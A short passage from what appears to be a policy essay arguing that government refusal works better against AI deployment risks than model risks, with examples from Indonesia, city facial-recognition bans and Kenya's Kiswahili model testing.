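Refusal works better when a country can withhold something that others need, as Indonesia did with its virus samples, or when refusing keeps the danger out. A city that rejects facial recognition protects its residents from being misidentified, but a country that bans a foreign model can't keep out a pathogen made elsewhere with that model's help. The case for refusal is therefore much stronger for deployment risk than for model risk. Governments can also refuse selectively. Kenya, for instance, could keep testing models in Kiswahili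 while publicly declining to endorse the level of risk a company accepted when it released one.
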